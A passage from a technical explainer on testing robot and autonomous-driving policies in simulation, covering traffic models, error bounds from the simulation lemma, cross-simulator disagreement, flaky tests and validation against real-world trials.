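4. **Generate the next frames.** The world model starts from random noise and removes it in four steps, guided by the earlier frames and the hand's movement. Each pass produces four video frames.
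5. **Return the newest frame to the policy.** The cycle repeats until the run has lasted 30 seconds, or about 450 frames.
6. **Score the video.** The software picks one frame per second and gives them to GPT-4o, a vision-language model, in two batches of 15. GPT-4o scores each batch from 0 to 5, and the higher score counts. If the first batch already shows success, the software skips the second.

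In step 3, the software calculates joint positions as if the arm moved exactly as commanded. If the hand presses against a table that would stop a real arm, the calculated positions keep changing, and the policy receives positions that a real robot could not have reached.

The scoring has to separate the policy's mistakes from the simulator's. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, a plain success-or-failure score blames the policy. Jeon and colleagues' scale gives partial credit instead:

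| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the target but doesn't finish, or the world model fails while the robot is handling it |
| 3 | The world model fails at the moment of contact |
| 2 | The robot moves close to the target but doesn't handle it |
| 1 | The world model fails during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

GPT-4o judges success only from the two fixed cameras. The wrist camera moves quickly and produces more artefacts, so it serves only to detect world-model errors.

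This scale works better for ranking policies than for measuring how often they succeed. A policy that was about to drop the object gets a 3 or 4 if the video breaks down first, which may be too high. A policy that finishes the task within 15 seconds and then knocks everything over gets a 5. The average scores ranked eight policies almost exactly as real trials had, but an average of 3.2 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate.

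The 4,186 runs took 100 hours on an H100 data-centre graphics processor, or about 86 seconds per 30-second run. Jeon and colleagues say the hardest part is still keeping objects consistent during prolonged contact with the robot. Tasks such as folding or assembly are therefore poor candidates for this kind of test.

### Log replay and the following car

A simulator also has to move the other road users, however it produces its images. The simplest method is log replay, which can go wrong in the pedestrian example if a second car is following the first.

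In the recording, the following car also travels at 10 m/s, 12 m behind. The human driver in front begins to brake at 3 m/s² one second after the pedestrian sets off. The following driver reacts a second later, brakes equally hard and stops 2 m behind.

Now a more cautious policy drives the front car. It brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as the pedestrian sets off and stops 13.3 m short of the crossing line, 10 m further back than the human driver did. The replayed follower sticks to its recording, so it starts braking only after 2 seconds. One second later, still moving at 7 m/s, it hits the front car, which has slowed to 1 m/s. A real driver with the same reaction time would have braked a second earlier and again stopped 2 m behind. The collision is a spurious failure, one that occurs only in simulation.

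Log replay can also make a dangerous policy look safe. On this recording, it fails the cautious policy but passes the crude policy from the original example, which brakes at 8 m/s² after 2 seconds. The replayed follower starts braking at the same moment, in response to a human driver who is no longer there, and stops about 1.6 m behind. A real driver would respond a second later and have to brake at more than 6 m/s² to avoid a crash.

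nuPlan's closed-loop score penalises only collisions that are the tested car's fault. That rule removes many spurious rear-end crashes, but it may also excuse a car that really does brake without reason.

Log replay still has arguments in its favor. *DriveE2E* uses it because simulating every road user's reactions would be too slow at busy junctions, and because existing reactive models can behave erratically in dense traffic. It also notes that no robust criteria exist for deciding whether those models react realistically. As long as the tested car stays close to the recorded path and timing, log replay has the advantage that every movement comes from a real person.

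### The Intelligent Driver Model

IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap $s^*$ consists of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a time headway $T$, and an extra amount that grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead. On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes, and the car accelerates until it reaches $v_0$. When the actual gap is smaller than the desired one, that term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

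With $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $a = 1$ m/s², $b = 2.25$ m/s², $s_0 = 2$ m and $T = 1$ s, the desired gap is 12 m when both vehicles travel at 10 m/s. This equals the gap in the example, so the follower nearly holds its speed. When the cautious policy starts to brake, the follower slows too. It never brakes harder than about 3 m/s² and stops a little under 2 m behind, so the spurious collision no longer occurs.

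But the danger of abrupt braking is even harder to detect with IDM than with log replay. The formula contains no reaction time, so an IDM follower starts slowing the instant the car ahead does. It therefore stops safely even behind the crude policy, where an inattentive human might not.

In nuPlan, each IDM vehicle starts at its recorded position and speed, then follows the centre of its lane. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, applies IDM only to vehicles, on the grounds that pedestrians and cyclists are often uncooperative and hard to model. So even in nuPlan's reactive mode, the pedestrian in the example would not stop or step back.

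The larger weakness of IDM vehicles is that they take no account of cars in neighbouring lanes. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that IDM vehicles ignore a car that is trying to change lanes and brake too hard if it merges anyway. A planner can exploit this by forcing its way in. At a junction, however, the same flaw can make an IDM vehicle drive into the tested car's path when a human would have given way.

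### Learned traffic agents

A learned traffic agent is itself a policy, trained on recordings to move as human drivers do. Hagedorn and colleagues use one named SMART. Every half second, it uses the last second of traffic to predict each vehicle's next movement from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Training took four days on a single graphics processor.

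Hagedorn and colleagues always select the most probable movement, which makes each run repeatable but also means that every driver does the most typical thing. This may be acceptable for comparing two planners, but measuring how often something unusual happens requires agents that sometimes behave unusually.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. To save time and keep the traffic stable, the model controls only the vehicles most involved with the tested car, judged by distance, relative speed and heading. The others remain on log replay.

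Testers need some way to tell whether such agents are realistic. Comparing each vehicle's position with the recording would penalise valid alternatives, as it does for planners, so realism scores compare distributions instead. The Realism Meta-Metric, from a public competition for traffic simulators, combines scores for motion, staying on the road and interaction. Peng and colleagues measured several such properties over 8-second runs:

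| Traffic | Mismatch in time-to-collision | Variety of movement | Vehicles off the road | Collisions with the tested car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 0.988 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| IDM | 6.15 | 0.841 | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Peng and colleagues' agents | 1.49 | 0.987 | 4.8% | 1.5% |

The mismatch column compares how often vehicles nearly collide in simulation and in the recordings, and lower is better. Peng and colleagues also treat fewer vehicles off the road as better, but a realistic simulation should match the recorded figure. IDM's vehicles never leave the road, which is a sign that they drive too neatly to be realistic.

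These scores only show whether traffic looks normal around one tested car, whose planner was trained to imitate humans. A tester also needs to know how the agents respond to a car that does something no human in the recordings did. *ReactSim-Bench* tests this with 2,636 scenarios in which the automated car departs from the recording in its speed, direction or lateral position. It checks whether the surrounding agents avoid collisions, stay on the road and move in physically possible ways.

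### Adversarial agents

An adversarial agent tries to make the policy fail. For example, a car might brake suddenly, cut in or turn across the policy's path. A script or an optimisation method chooses the moment. The simulation platform of Zhao and colleagues offers adversarial traffic alongside log replay and IDM. The colliding vehicle in NeuroNCAP is a simple scripted adversary that follows a fixed course and doesn't respond to the tested car.

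Adversarial agents expose weaknesses in far fewer runs than ordinary traffic would need, but the failures they find require interpretation. If the pedestrian in the example sets off when the car is 5 m away, a car that needs 6.25 m to stop can't brake in time to stop before the crossing line. A useful adversarial test limits its agents to behaviour that real people show and checks that a competent driver could have avoided the crash. Because the agents are designed to provoke failures, the share of runs that end in a crash doesn't measure how often crashes would happen in normal traffic.

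### How the traffic model changes the ranking

Peng and colleagues ran the same planners in nuPlan with IDM traffic and with their own learned agents. They used a randomly chosen set of scenarios and a hard set, made up of the scenarios in which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed had scored lowest.

| Planner | Type | Random, IDM | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
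| PDM-Hybrid | rules with learned corrections | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | learned | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM | rules | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | learned | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel | learned | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
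| Human driver's recorded path | – | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The traffic model doesn't affect the order of the eight planners in the random scenarios, but in the hard ones it moves Diffusion-Planner from third to first and PlanTF from fifth to second, both overtaking the two PDM planners. The rank correlation between the two hard-scenario columns is 0.71.

Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefit from IDM's simple behaviour and that realistic traffic brings out the strengths of learned planners. Hagedorn and colleagues' comparison of 14 planners under IDM and SMART supports the first conclusion, because rule-based planners did worse with learned traffic in the harder scenarios.

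It is less certain that learned traffic helps learned planners. RasterModel, a learned planner, scored lower in both sets. With SMART traffic, nearly all planners scored lower overall, and those trained by imitation got worse even in simple scenarios, although many planners improved at lane changes and turns. The two studies give different answers, though their scenario sets were not all the same.

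Another explanation is that planners trained on recordings do best in traffic that resembles those recordings. On the hard set, the human driver's path scores 17 points higher with Peng and colleagues' agents than with IDM, so their traffic apparently accommodates the recorded behaviour better. Results under log replay fit this pattern. *MDG* (2025), which proposes another traffic model, lists Diffusion-Planner at 89.9 with log replay and 82.8 with IDM, while PDM-Closed scores almost the same in both, as Dauner and colleagues also found. *CaRL* describes the same difficulty for imitation planners in general. Its own policy, which learned by driving in the simulator, scores about 91 in both kinds of traffic.

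The scoring rules may contribute too. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule-based controller with human drivers in 150 recorded scenarios. On 16 safety and traffic rules that don't refer to the recording, the average difference was 0.04 percentage points. On two rules that reward staying close to the recorded path, the controller was 10.1 points worse. Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that such rules partly explain the shifts that Peng and Hagedorn both report, because reactive traffic makes the recorded path harder to follow. This doesn't fit Peng and colleagues' results well, because the recorded path became easier to follow in them. Hajieghrary and colleagues also used a different simulator and their own set of rules, so their figures show that the bias exists but not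 how large it is in nuPlan.

It therefore makes sense to test the leading planners with more than one traffic model. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, reports results under log replay, IDM and SMART. If the planners' ranking changes between models, the tester should look at the scenarios responsible. A planner that drops because it can no longer push in front of passive cars has a real weakness, but a drop caused by an agent hitting the planner's car from behind may not reflect one.

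### Matching the model to the purpose

The most detailed simulator isn't always the best choice. Rendering images for a planner that only receives object lists uses extra computation without giving the planner more information, and elaborate traffic adds little to a test of whether a camera system detects a stationary lorry.

| Purpose | Motion and sensors | Other road users | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
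| Comparing driving planners | Motion model with perfect perception | IDM and at least one learned model | The ranking depends on the traffic model |
| Comparing robot policies | Physics engine if contact forces matter; world model if building the scene costs too much | Usually none | Guessed friction, or objects that vanish |
| Testing perception | Reconstructed scene near the recorded path; physics engine for rain, pedestrians or large deviations | Log replay, if the car keeps to the recorded timing | Artefacts at close range, or artificial-looking images |
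| Finding failures | Motion model for planning faults; physics engine for faults in perception or vehicle control | Adversarial agents within realistic limits | Crashes that nobody could avoid or that only the simulator produces |
| Estimating rates | Whatever reproduces the causes of failure most faithfully, with real trials to correct it | Learned agents that vary as real drivers do; no adversarial agents | A small error in the model can outweigh a rare event |

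## How errors in the model become wrong verdicts

Every environment model has errors, for example in tyre grip, camera images or the reaction time of the driver behind. Only some of these errors make the verdict wrong. The simulation lemma, a result from reinforcement-learning theory, bounds how much small errors at each step can change the outcome of a whole run.

### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures the difference between the true transition rule $P$ and the modelled rule $\hat{P}$ by their total variation distance. For a given state and action, this distance is one minus the overlap between the two rules. The overlap is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities that the rules assign to each state. If the real car skids with probability 3% and the simulated car with probability 2%, but they otherwise behave alike, the overlap is 0.99 and the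 distance is 0.01.

Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state and for every action. The argument then has four steps.

1. Start a real run and a simulated run in the same state. The policy is the same in both, so it chooses each action with the same probability.
2. The two rules overlap by at least $1 - \varepsilon$. It is therefore possible to pair the runs so that both move to the same next state with at least that probability.
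3. As long as the runs have stayed together, the first two steps apply again. After $T$ steps, the runs are still identical with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^T$.
4. The oracle gives identical runs the same verdict. Only the remaining pairs can produce different ones.

So for any yes-or-no outcome, such as a failed run,

$$\left|\Pr\nolimits_{P}(\text{fail}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\hat{P}}(\text{fail})\right| \le 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T.$$

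The lemma alone can't support a claim about rare failures. A model with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ matches reality on 99.9% of the probability at every step, but over 100 steps, or 10 seconds of driving, the simulated and real failure probabilities can differ by up to $1 - 0.999^{100}$, about 9.5 percentage points. If the car fails once in 10,000 simulated runs, the real rate could be anything from zero to about 950 in 10,000. Reducing the possible difference to one in 10,000 would take an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a million, and even then the real failure rate could be double the simulated one.

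This bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because some models reach it exactly. A policy that never fails in reality will fail 9.5% of simulated 100-step runs if the simulator has a 0.1% chance per step of a glitch that causes a crash. If the hazard instead exists in reality and the simulator omits it, the policy fails 9.5% of real runs and no simulated ones. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses a two-state example of this kind to show that its bound can't be improved.

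### Linear or quadratic growth

Researchers usually state the lemma for a sum of rewards instead of a pass or fail. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ then plays the part of the horizon, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to about 100 steps. If the simulator scores each step correctly and only its transitions are wrong, the classic bound is

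$$\left|J_P(\pi) - J_{\hat{P}}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this growth quadratic in the horizon, while Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls it linear. Their mathematics agrees, because Jiang writes the bound as the largest possible return times $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the largest possible return is itself $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a longer run, the simulation has more time to diverge from reality and more reward to get wrong. With a pass/fail score, the maximum is 1 however long the run lasts, so the error grows at most linearly, by about $\varepsilon$ per step.

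The classic bound overstates the damage when $\varepsilon$ or the horizon is large, because it keeps adding new divergence after the two worlds have nothing left in common. Lobel and Parr track the remaining overlap instead and obtain

$$\left|J_P(\pi) - J_{\hat{P}}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, no return can exceed 100. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the classic bound is 9.9 and the tight bound is 9.0, so the improvement hardly matters. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the classic bound is 198, which is useless because it exceeds 100, while the tight bound is about 66.

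Training methods can avoid some of this growth by using a learned model for only a few steps at a time; Luo and colleagues mention studies that use fewer than ten. A test, however, has to run until the car has stopped or the robot has finished. Luo and colleagues also describe models that predict many steps at once from a planned sequence of actions. Such a model doesn't take its own predictions as input within those steps, but a policy under test would have to choose its actions in advance, so the test would no longer be closed-loop.

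### Why the real gap is often smaller

For most physical simulators, the lemma gives no useful bound. Suppose the simulated car brakes at exactly 8 m/s² and the real one at exactly 7.9. After one step their speeds differ slightly, so the two rules have no overlap, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is 100%. Yet the crude policy from the pedestrian example passes in both worlds, stopping 3.75 m short of the crossing line in simulation and 3.67 m short in reality.

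Total variation treats a difference of a centimetre like a difference of a kilometre, and it counts differences that can't affect the result. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static copies the scene poorly, but it still scores every policy correctly if the static doesn't affect the task. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, and a policy that keeps correcting its position can correct for a small error in the motion model, just as it corrects for its own errors.

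Jiang argues that smoothness probably explains why models that are only approximately right can work. If a small change in the state causes only a small change in the expected return, a prediction close to the true next state is good enough. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derive a bound from this idea in *On Training in Imagination*. The bound requires that small differences between states don't grow too fast from one step to the next.

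The bound held in all 525 artificial control problems tested, which had deterministic dynamics, but it was typically far too pessimistic. At the median, it was 29 times the actual difference in return on a standard family of control problems and 286 times on a synthetic one. In the worst cases, though, the actual difference was more than 99.9% of the bound. A tester who doesn't know which kind of case they have therefore can't assume that the error is 29 times smaller than the bound.

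### Errors near the pass mark

A pass/fail verdict changes abruptly at a threshold, so a small error in the model can reverse it. The oracle in the pedestrian example requires a clearance of at least 1 m. Suppose the road is wet and the simulated car brakes at 5.5 m/s². The crude policy then keeps about 1.09 m from the pedestrian and passes. If the real car manages only 5.4 m/s², the clearance is about 0.97 m and the run fails. This error of less than 2% reverses the verdict, while the slightly smaller error between 8 and 7.9 m/s² had no effect on it.

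The number of wrong verdicts therefore depends on how many scenarios end near the threshold as well as on the size of the model's errors. If testers record the clearance and not just the verdict, they can tell a pass at 3.75 m from a pass at 1.09 m and check the second more carefully. This doesn't help much when the outcome changes abruptly, for example depending on whether a detector detects the pedestrian.

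### Errors where the policy goes

Developers often report a simulator's average accuracy on recorded data. Dann and colleagues object that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

In the pedestrian example, suppose hard braking makes up one in 1,000 steps in the recordings used to build the model. If the model is completely wrong about hard braking and perfect otherwise, its average error on those recordings is 0.1%. But the crude policy brakes at 8 m/s² for more than a third of its run, so the model is wrong for more than a third of the steps in that run.

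Jiang's version of the lemma averages the error over the states and actions that the policy would meet in the real environment. If no combination of state and action is more than $C$ times as common under the policy as in the recordings, this average is at most $C$ times the average over the recordings. In the braking example, $C$ is nearly 400. If the policy would meet a combination that never occurs in the recordings, there is no finite $C$, and the average over the recordings gives no guarantee.

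Luo and colleagues present another version, which uses the error on the recorded data and adds a term for how far the tested policy departs from the one that collected the data. That term doesn't shrink as the model improves. Suppose the recorded drivers brake half the time in some situation, and the tested policy brakes 50.25% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this difference alone makes the bound as large as the largest possible return. The bound is far too pessimistic for practical use, but it shows why a low error on human driving isn't enough to certify a simulator for a policy that drives differently.

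A generative world model learns what follows from the actions people took. When a policy takes an action that people rarely or never took in that situation, the model has to extrapolate, and the resulting video may look as convincing as any other. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap.

Oefinger and colleagues tested whether driving world models that generate good images also respond correctly to commands. They gave two models, Vista and Epona, 400 clips with commanded manoeuvres, such as a left curve or a stop. A separate network then estimated from each generated video what the car had done.

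| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video in a standard quality measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of videos showing the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 0.125) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested run with an average path error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced slightly better video but followed commands much less well. Two models can't establish a general rule, and the network used to evaluate the videos has an average path error of 0.77 m even on real footage. But the gap between the models is larger than that error, and even the model that followed commands better often showed a car departing from them. Both were poor at starting and stopping, so neither could be relied on in a test like the pedestrian example, which depends on the car stopping. Oefinger and colleagues propose a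 ladder of evidence for such models, which starts with image quality and ends with agreement between simulated and real results.

### Policies trained in the simulator that tests them

The simulation lemma bounds the error for a policy chosen independently of the simulator's mistakes. Developers often choose a policy because it did well in the simulator, which makes it more likely that the simulator overrates the policy.

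Suppose a developer has 100 equally good policies, and model error shifts each one's simulated pass rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring policy will look about 5 points better than it is. Reinforcement learning does the same kind of search on a much larger scale, adjusting the policy over millions of steps towards whatever raises the simulated return, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Dann and colleagues call this simulator exploitation, and describe policies that are brilliant in simulation but fail catastrophically in the real world.

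Planners that force their way in front of IDM cars exploit an error of this kind. A test in the same simulator can't reveal it, because the same cars brake again. The score may rise as the policy gets worse at real driving. CaRL's policy was at risk of this because it was trained in nuPlan and also earned its high score there, although the score alone doesn't show that it exploited any errors. Running a policy in a different simulator may expose its reliance on the first simulator's errors, provided that the second doesn't share them.

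Dann and colleagues propose designing simulators on the assumption that policies will exploit their errors. An adversary searches for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most, and the model is then trained to reduce that difference. Real data from situations where the adversary succeeds is more useful than further data from ordinary driving. In experiments on small control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. However, it needs real data from behaviour that looks good only in a faulty simulator, which could be dangerous to collect with a full-size car.

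### Spurious and missed failures

A wrong verdict can be a spurious failure or a missed failure. A spurious failure happens only in the simulation, like the replayed car's collision with the car driven by the cautious policy. A missed failure is a real failure that the simulation doesn't show, such as one on a wet road, where the real car brakes less well than its model.

Engineers lose time investigating a spurious failure, and the harm is greater if they make a sound policy worse to avoid it. But they can inspect the failed run, and a careful look may reveal the simulator's mistake. A missed failure looks like any other pass, so the tester has no reason to pick it out from thousands of others, and the first sign of trouble may be a crash on the road.

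A stricter oracle misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. Requiring 1.5 m of clearance in simulation instead of 1 m would have failed the car that brakes at 5.5 m/s², avoiding a missed failure if the real car is slightly worse. It would also fail some policies that keep a safe 1.2 m in reality. A tester looking for faults to fix may accept missing some if every reported fault is real. Missed failures are usually the greater worry when deciding whether to release the car.

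Spurious failures and missed failures can cancel out in the overall failure rate. If a simulator produces ten of each in 100 scenarios, its failure rate is exactly right even though 20 of its verdicts are wrong.

### The same scenarios in two simulators

Real trials are the obvious way to count wrong verdicts, but repeating a scenario in a second simulator is much cheaper. If the verdicts differ, at least one simulator is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because both simulators may contain the same error.

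In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that detects pedestrians and warns the driver but doesn't brake. They kept the scene simple, with a straight road, no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, a search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and produced 400 scenarios that ended in a collision or a near miss. They counted a scenario as a safety violation if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

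| Scenarios generated in | Verdict there | Number | Same verdict in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | violation | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| PreScan | no violation | 171 | 133 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | violation | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | no violation | 164 | 164 (100%) |

The two searches produced almost the same number of violations, yet two thirds of those from PreScan (151) disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of these, the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45 they still came close, but the system detected the pedestrian. The study can't show which simulator is closer to reality. If Pro-SiVIC matched the real world, PreScan would have produced 151 spurious failures and missed 38 real ones, whereas if PreScan did, Pro-SiVIC would have produced 24 spurious failures and missed none.

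Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the scenarios were chosen. The search kept those with the smallest distances between car and pedestrian in one simulator, so it favoured cases in which that simulator's peculiarities brought the two together. Small shifts across a threshold don't explain all of the disagreement, because the smallest distance changed by at least 4 m in 62 of the 400 PreScan scenarios.

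The explanations also differed. Statistical analysis of the PreScan results mostly linked violations to the car's speed, while statistical analysis of the Pro-SiVIC results linked most of them to the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only condition common to both was a car travelling at 72 km/h or more. Engineers might therefore have tried to fix different faults depending on which simulator they used.

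Studies of systems that steer the car themselves have found similar disagreements. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran three lane-keeping networks in BeamNG and two simpler simulators, Udacity and Donkey. On one 70 m road with three bends, one network kept the car in its lane in Udacity but let it leave the lane in the other two. On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator also occurred in both others. The networks had been trained on images from all three, so unfamiliar graphics are not an obvious explanation.

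Sorokin and colleagues call a failure valid if it occurs in every simulator and treat it as a true defect of the driving system. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but it can discard a real fault that only one simulator models well enough to show. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) instead combines the failure probabilities from two simulators to predict failures in a digital twin, a simulator meant to match a particular physical system. According to Sorokin and colleagues, the combination predicted the twin's failures better than either simulator alone.

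### The same scenario run twice

A simulator can give different results when the same test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in CARLA between repeated tests with the same initial conditions and sequence of events. Software engineers call a test flaky if it gives inconsistent results when repeated. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) call a test hard flaky if its verdict changes between pass and fail.

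Timing is a common cause. If the policy and simulator run as separate programs, a busy processor can delay an action until the next simulated step, and the car then brakes a tenth of a second later. Borg and colleagues found that their system missed about one in five messages from Pro-SiVIC because it couldn't read them fast enough. They ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other causes for a small wheeled robot, including the physics engine, floating-point rounding and image processing. Feedback can then amplify a tiny difference enough to change the verdict, especially when the run ends near the pass mark.

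Sometimes the variation comes from the system under test. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) describes tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in which many failures were not fully reproducible with identical settings. One main reason was that Apollo isn't deterministic. The real car would presumably vary for the same reason, so this variation belongs in the test. The simulator also became slower and less responsive as it ran more cases, which is a fault of the test set-up.

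Estimates of how often verdicts change between runs depend on the definition of failure. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of the simulated driving tests were flaky, and the researchers discarded them when they built their dataset. Discarding flaky tests makes the data cleaner, but it can also remove the cases in which a policy is weakest, because a policy that only just copes with a scenario is especially likely to give mixed results.

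A single run can easily miss an intermittent failure, and even five runs may not catch it. If a policy fails a scenario 20% of the time, the chance that all five runs pass is 33%. Requiring every repeat to fail can also exclude intermittent failures. Sorokin and colleagues accepted a failure from a single-simulator search only if it occurred in all five repeats in each of the other two simulators. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs would pass that test only about 35% of the time, so some of the failures they rejected may have been intermittent rather than specific to one simulator. Reporting the share of repeats that fail helps distinguish intermittent failures from consistent ones.

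Fixing the random seed and making the simulator wait for the policy can remove much of the variation between runs. This helps engineers reproduce a fault while they repair it, but the verdict can still be wrong even if it is the same in every run.

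## Checking the simulator against reality

To find out whether a simulated result holds for the real car, the tester has to run some of the same tests on it. Running all of them is impractical, so the tester needs to decide beforehand what the simulator is for and how accurate it has to be for that purpose.

### Declaring the use

Engineers in safety-critical fields accept a simulator through a formal process called verification, validation and accreditation. Oefinger and colleagues take from it the principle that a simulator needs enough fidelity for its declared use, which may be far less than the highest fidelity available.

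For the pedestrian example, the declared use might be to test whether a braking policy keeps at least 1 m of clearance on a straight, dry road at speeds from 5 to 10 m/s. This use determines how accurate the simulator must be. In the original scenario, the crude policy starts to brake at 10 m/s, 10 m from the pedestrian. It passes if the real car brakes at 5.6 m/s² or more, so the simulated 8 m/s² could be considerably too high without changing the verdict.

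Extending the declared range to 10.8 m/s makes the requirement much stricter. At that speed, the car has only 8.4 m left when the pedestrian reaches its path. The simulated car still passes, with 1.11 m of clearance, but a real car that brakes 2% less hard fails. The motion model is therefore good enough for the narrower range but not for the wider one.

How accurate a simulator must be also depends on what the test is for. A simulator that makes two policies look worse than they are by the same amount can still show which is better, but it can't be used to measure how often either one fails.

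### Checking the parts

The next step is to compare each part of the environment model with its real counterpart. For the motion model, this means driving the real car through braking and steering manoeuvres and checking that the simulated car follows the same path at the same speeds. The simulator's declared use determines how closely the two must match, as in the braking example.

To check the simulated sensors, the tester can take real camera images, render the same scene from the same positions, and compare what the policy does with each set. If its detector finds a pedestrian at 30 m in the real images but at 22 m in the rendered ones, the difference will affect the test, however similar the images look to a person.

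The simulator has to be checked at positions the policy will reach. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually check a reconstructed scene by holding back one frame in every few from the recording and rendering those. The held-back frames lie between frames the software has used, so the check mainly measures interpolation. The paper cites work in which image quality was 3 to 12 decibels worse for a part of the scene that the recording hadn't covered, enough to reverse the ranking of reconstruction methods.

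The tester needs the same two checks for other road users as for learned traffic agents: realism scores, and tests in which the tested car departs from the recording.

Checking a simulator's parts doesn't replace checking the whole, because the parts may interact, but checking only the whole can miss errors that cancel each other. Suppose the simulated detector is 0.1 s too slow, and the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² while the real one brakes at 6.9 m/s². At 10 m/s, the slow detector adds 1 m to the stopping distance and the stronger brakes remove 1 m, so the errors cancel almost exactly. At 20 m/s, the simulated car stops 2 m too early, which a tester who compared only outcomes at 10 m/s would not discover.

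### Running paired trials

In paired trials, the tester runs the same policy through the same scenario once in simulation and once in reality. For the pedestrian example, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, a reasonable procedure is:

1. **Choose scenarios from the whole declared range.** Some should end near the pass mark, and the policy should be expected to fail some of them.
2. **Run the real trial and measure what happened.** The car may have approached at 9.8 m/s instead of the planned 10, and the dummy may have set off slightly late.
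3. **Give the simulator the measured values.** Otherwise the comparison mixes errors in the model with errors in carrying out the trial.
4. **Repeat both runs if the results vary.** A single pair can't distinguish a wrong model from an intermittent failure.
5. **Record the clearance as well as the verdict.** Two passes can still be metres apart.

Each pair then falls into one of four groups: both runs pass, both fail, only the simulated run fails (a spurious failure), or only the real run fails (a missed failure). The real failures matter most, because if the real car passes every trial, perfect agreement is no evidence that the simulated run would fail when the real one does.

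If 60 randomly chosen pairs of simulated and real trials all agree, the simulator could still be wrong in about 5% of such scenarios. The pairs also have to be ones that weren't used to tune the simulator. A developer who adjusts the friction until the simulator matches 60 trials learns very little from the match and needs further trials to check the adjusted version.

The tester should record which scenarios, kinds of policy and simulator version the result holds for. A comparison made with cautious policies may not hold for a policy that brakes late.

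### What regulators require

Rules on automated driving, including the new UN ones, now call for this kind of evidence. The UN's earlier guidelines for validating automated driving systems suggest checking separate models of the vehicle, sensors and surroundings first, then combinations of them, and finally the integrated system.

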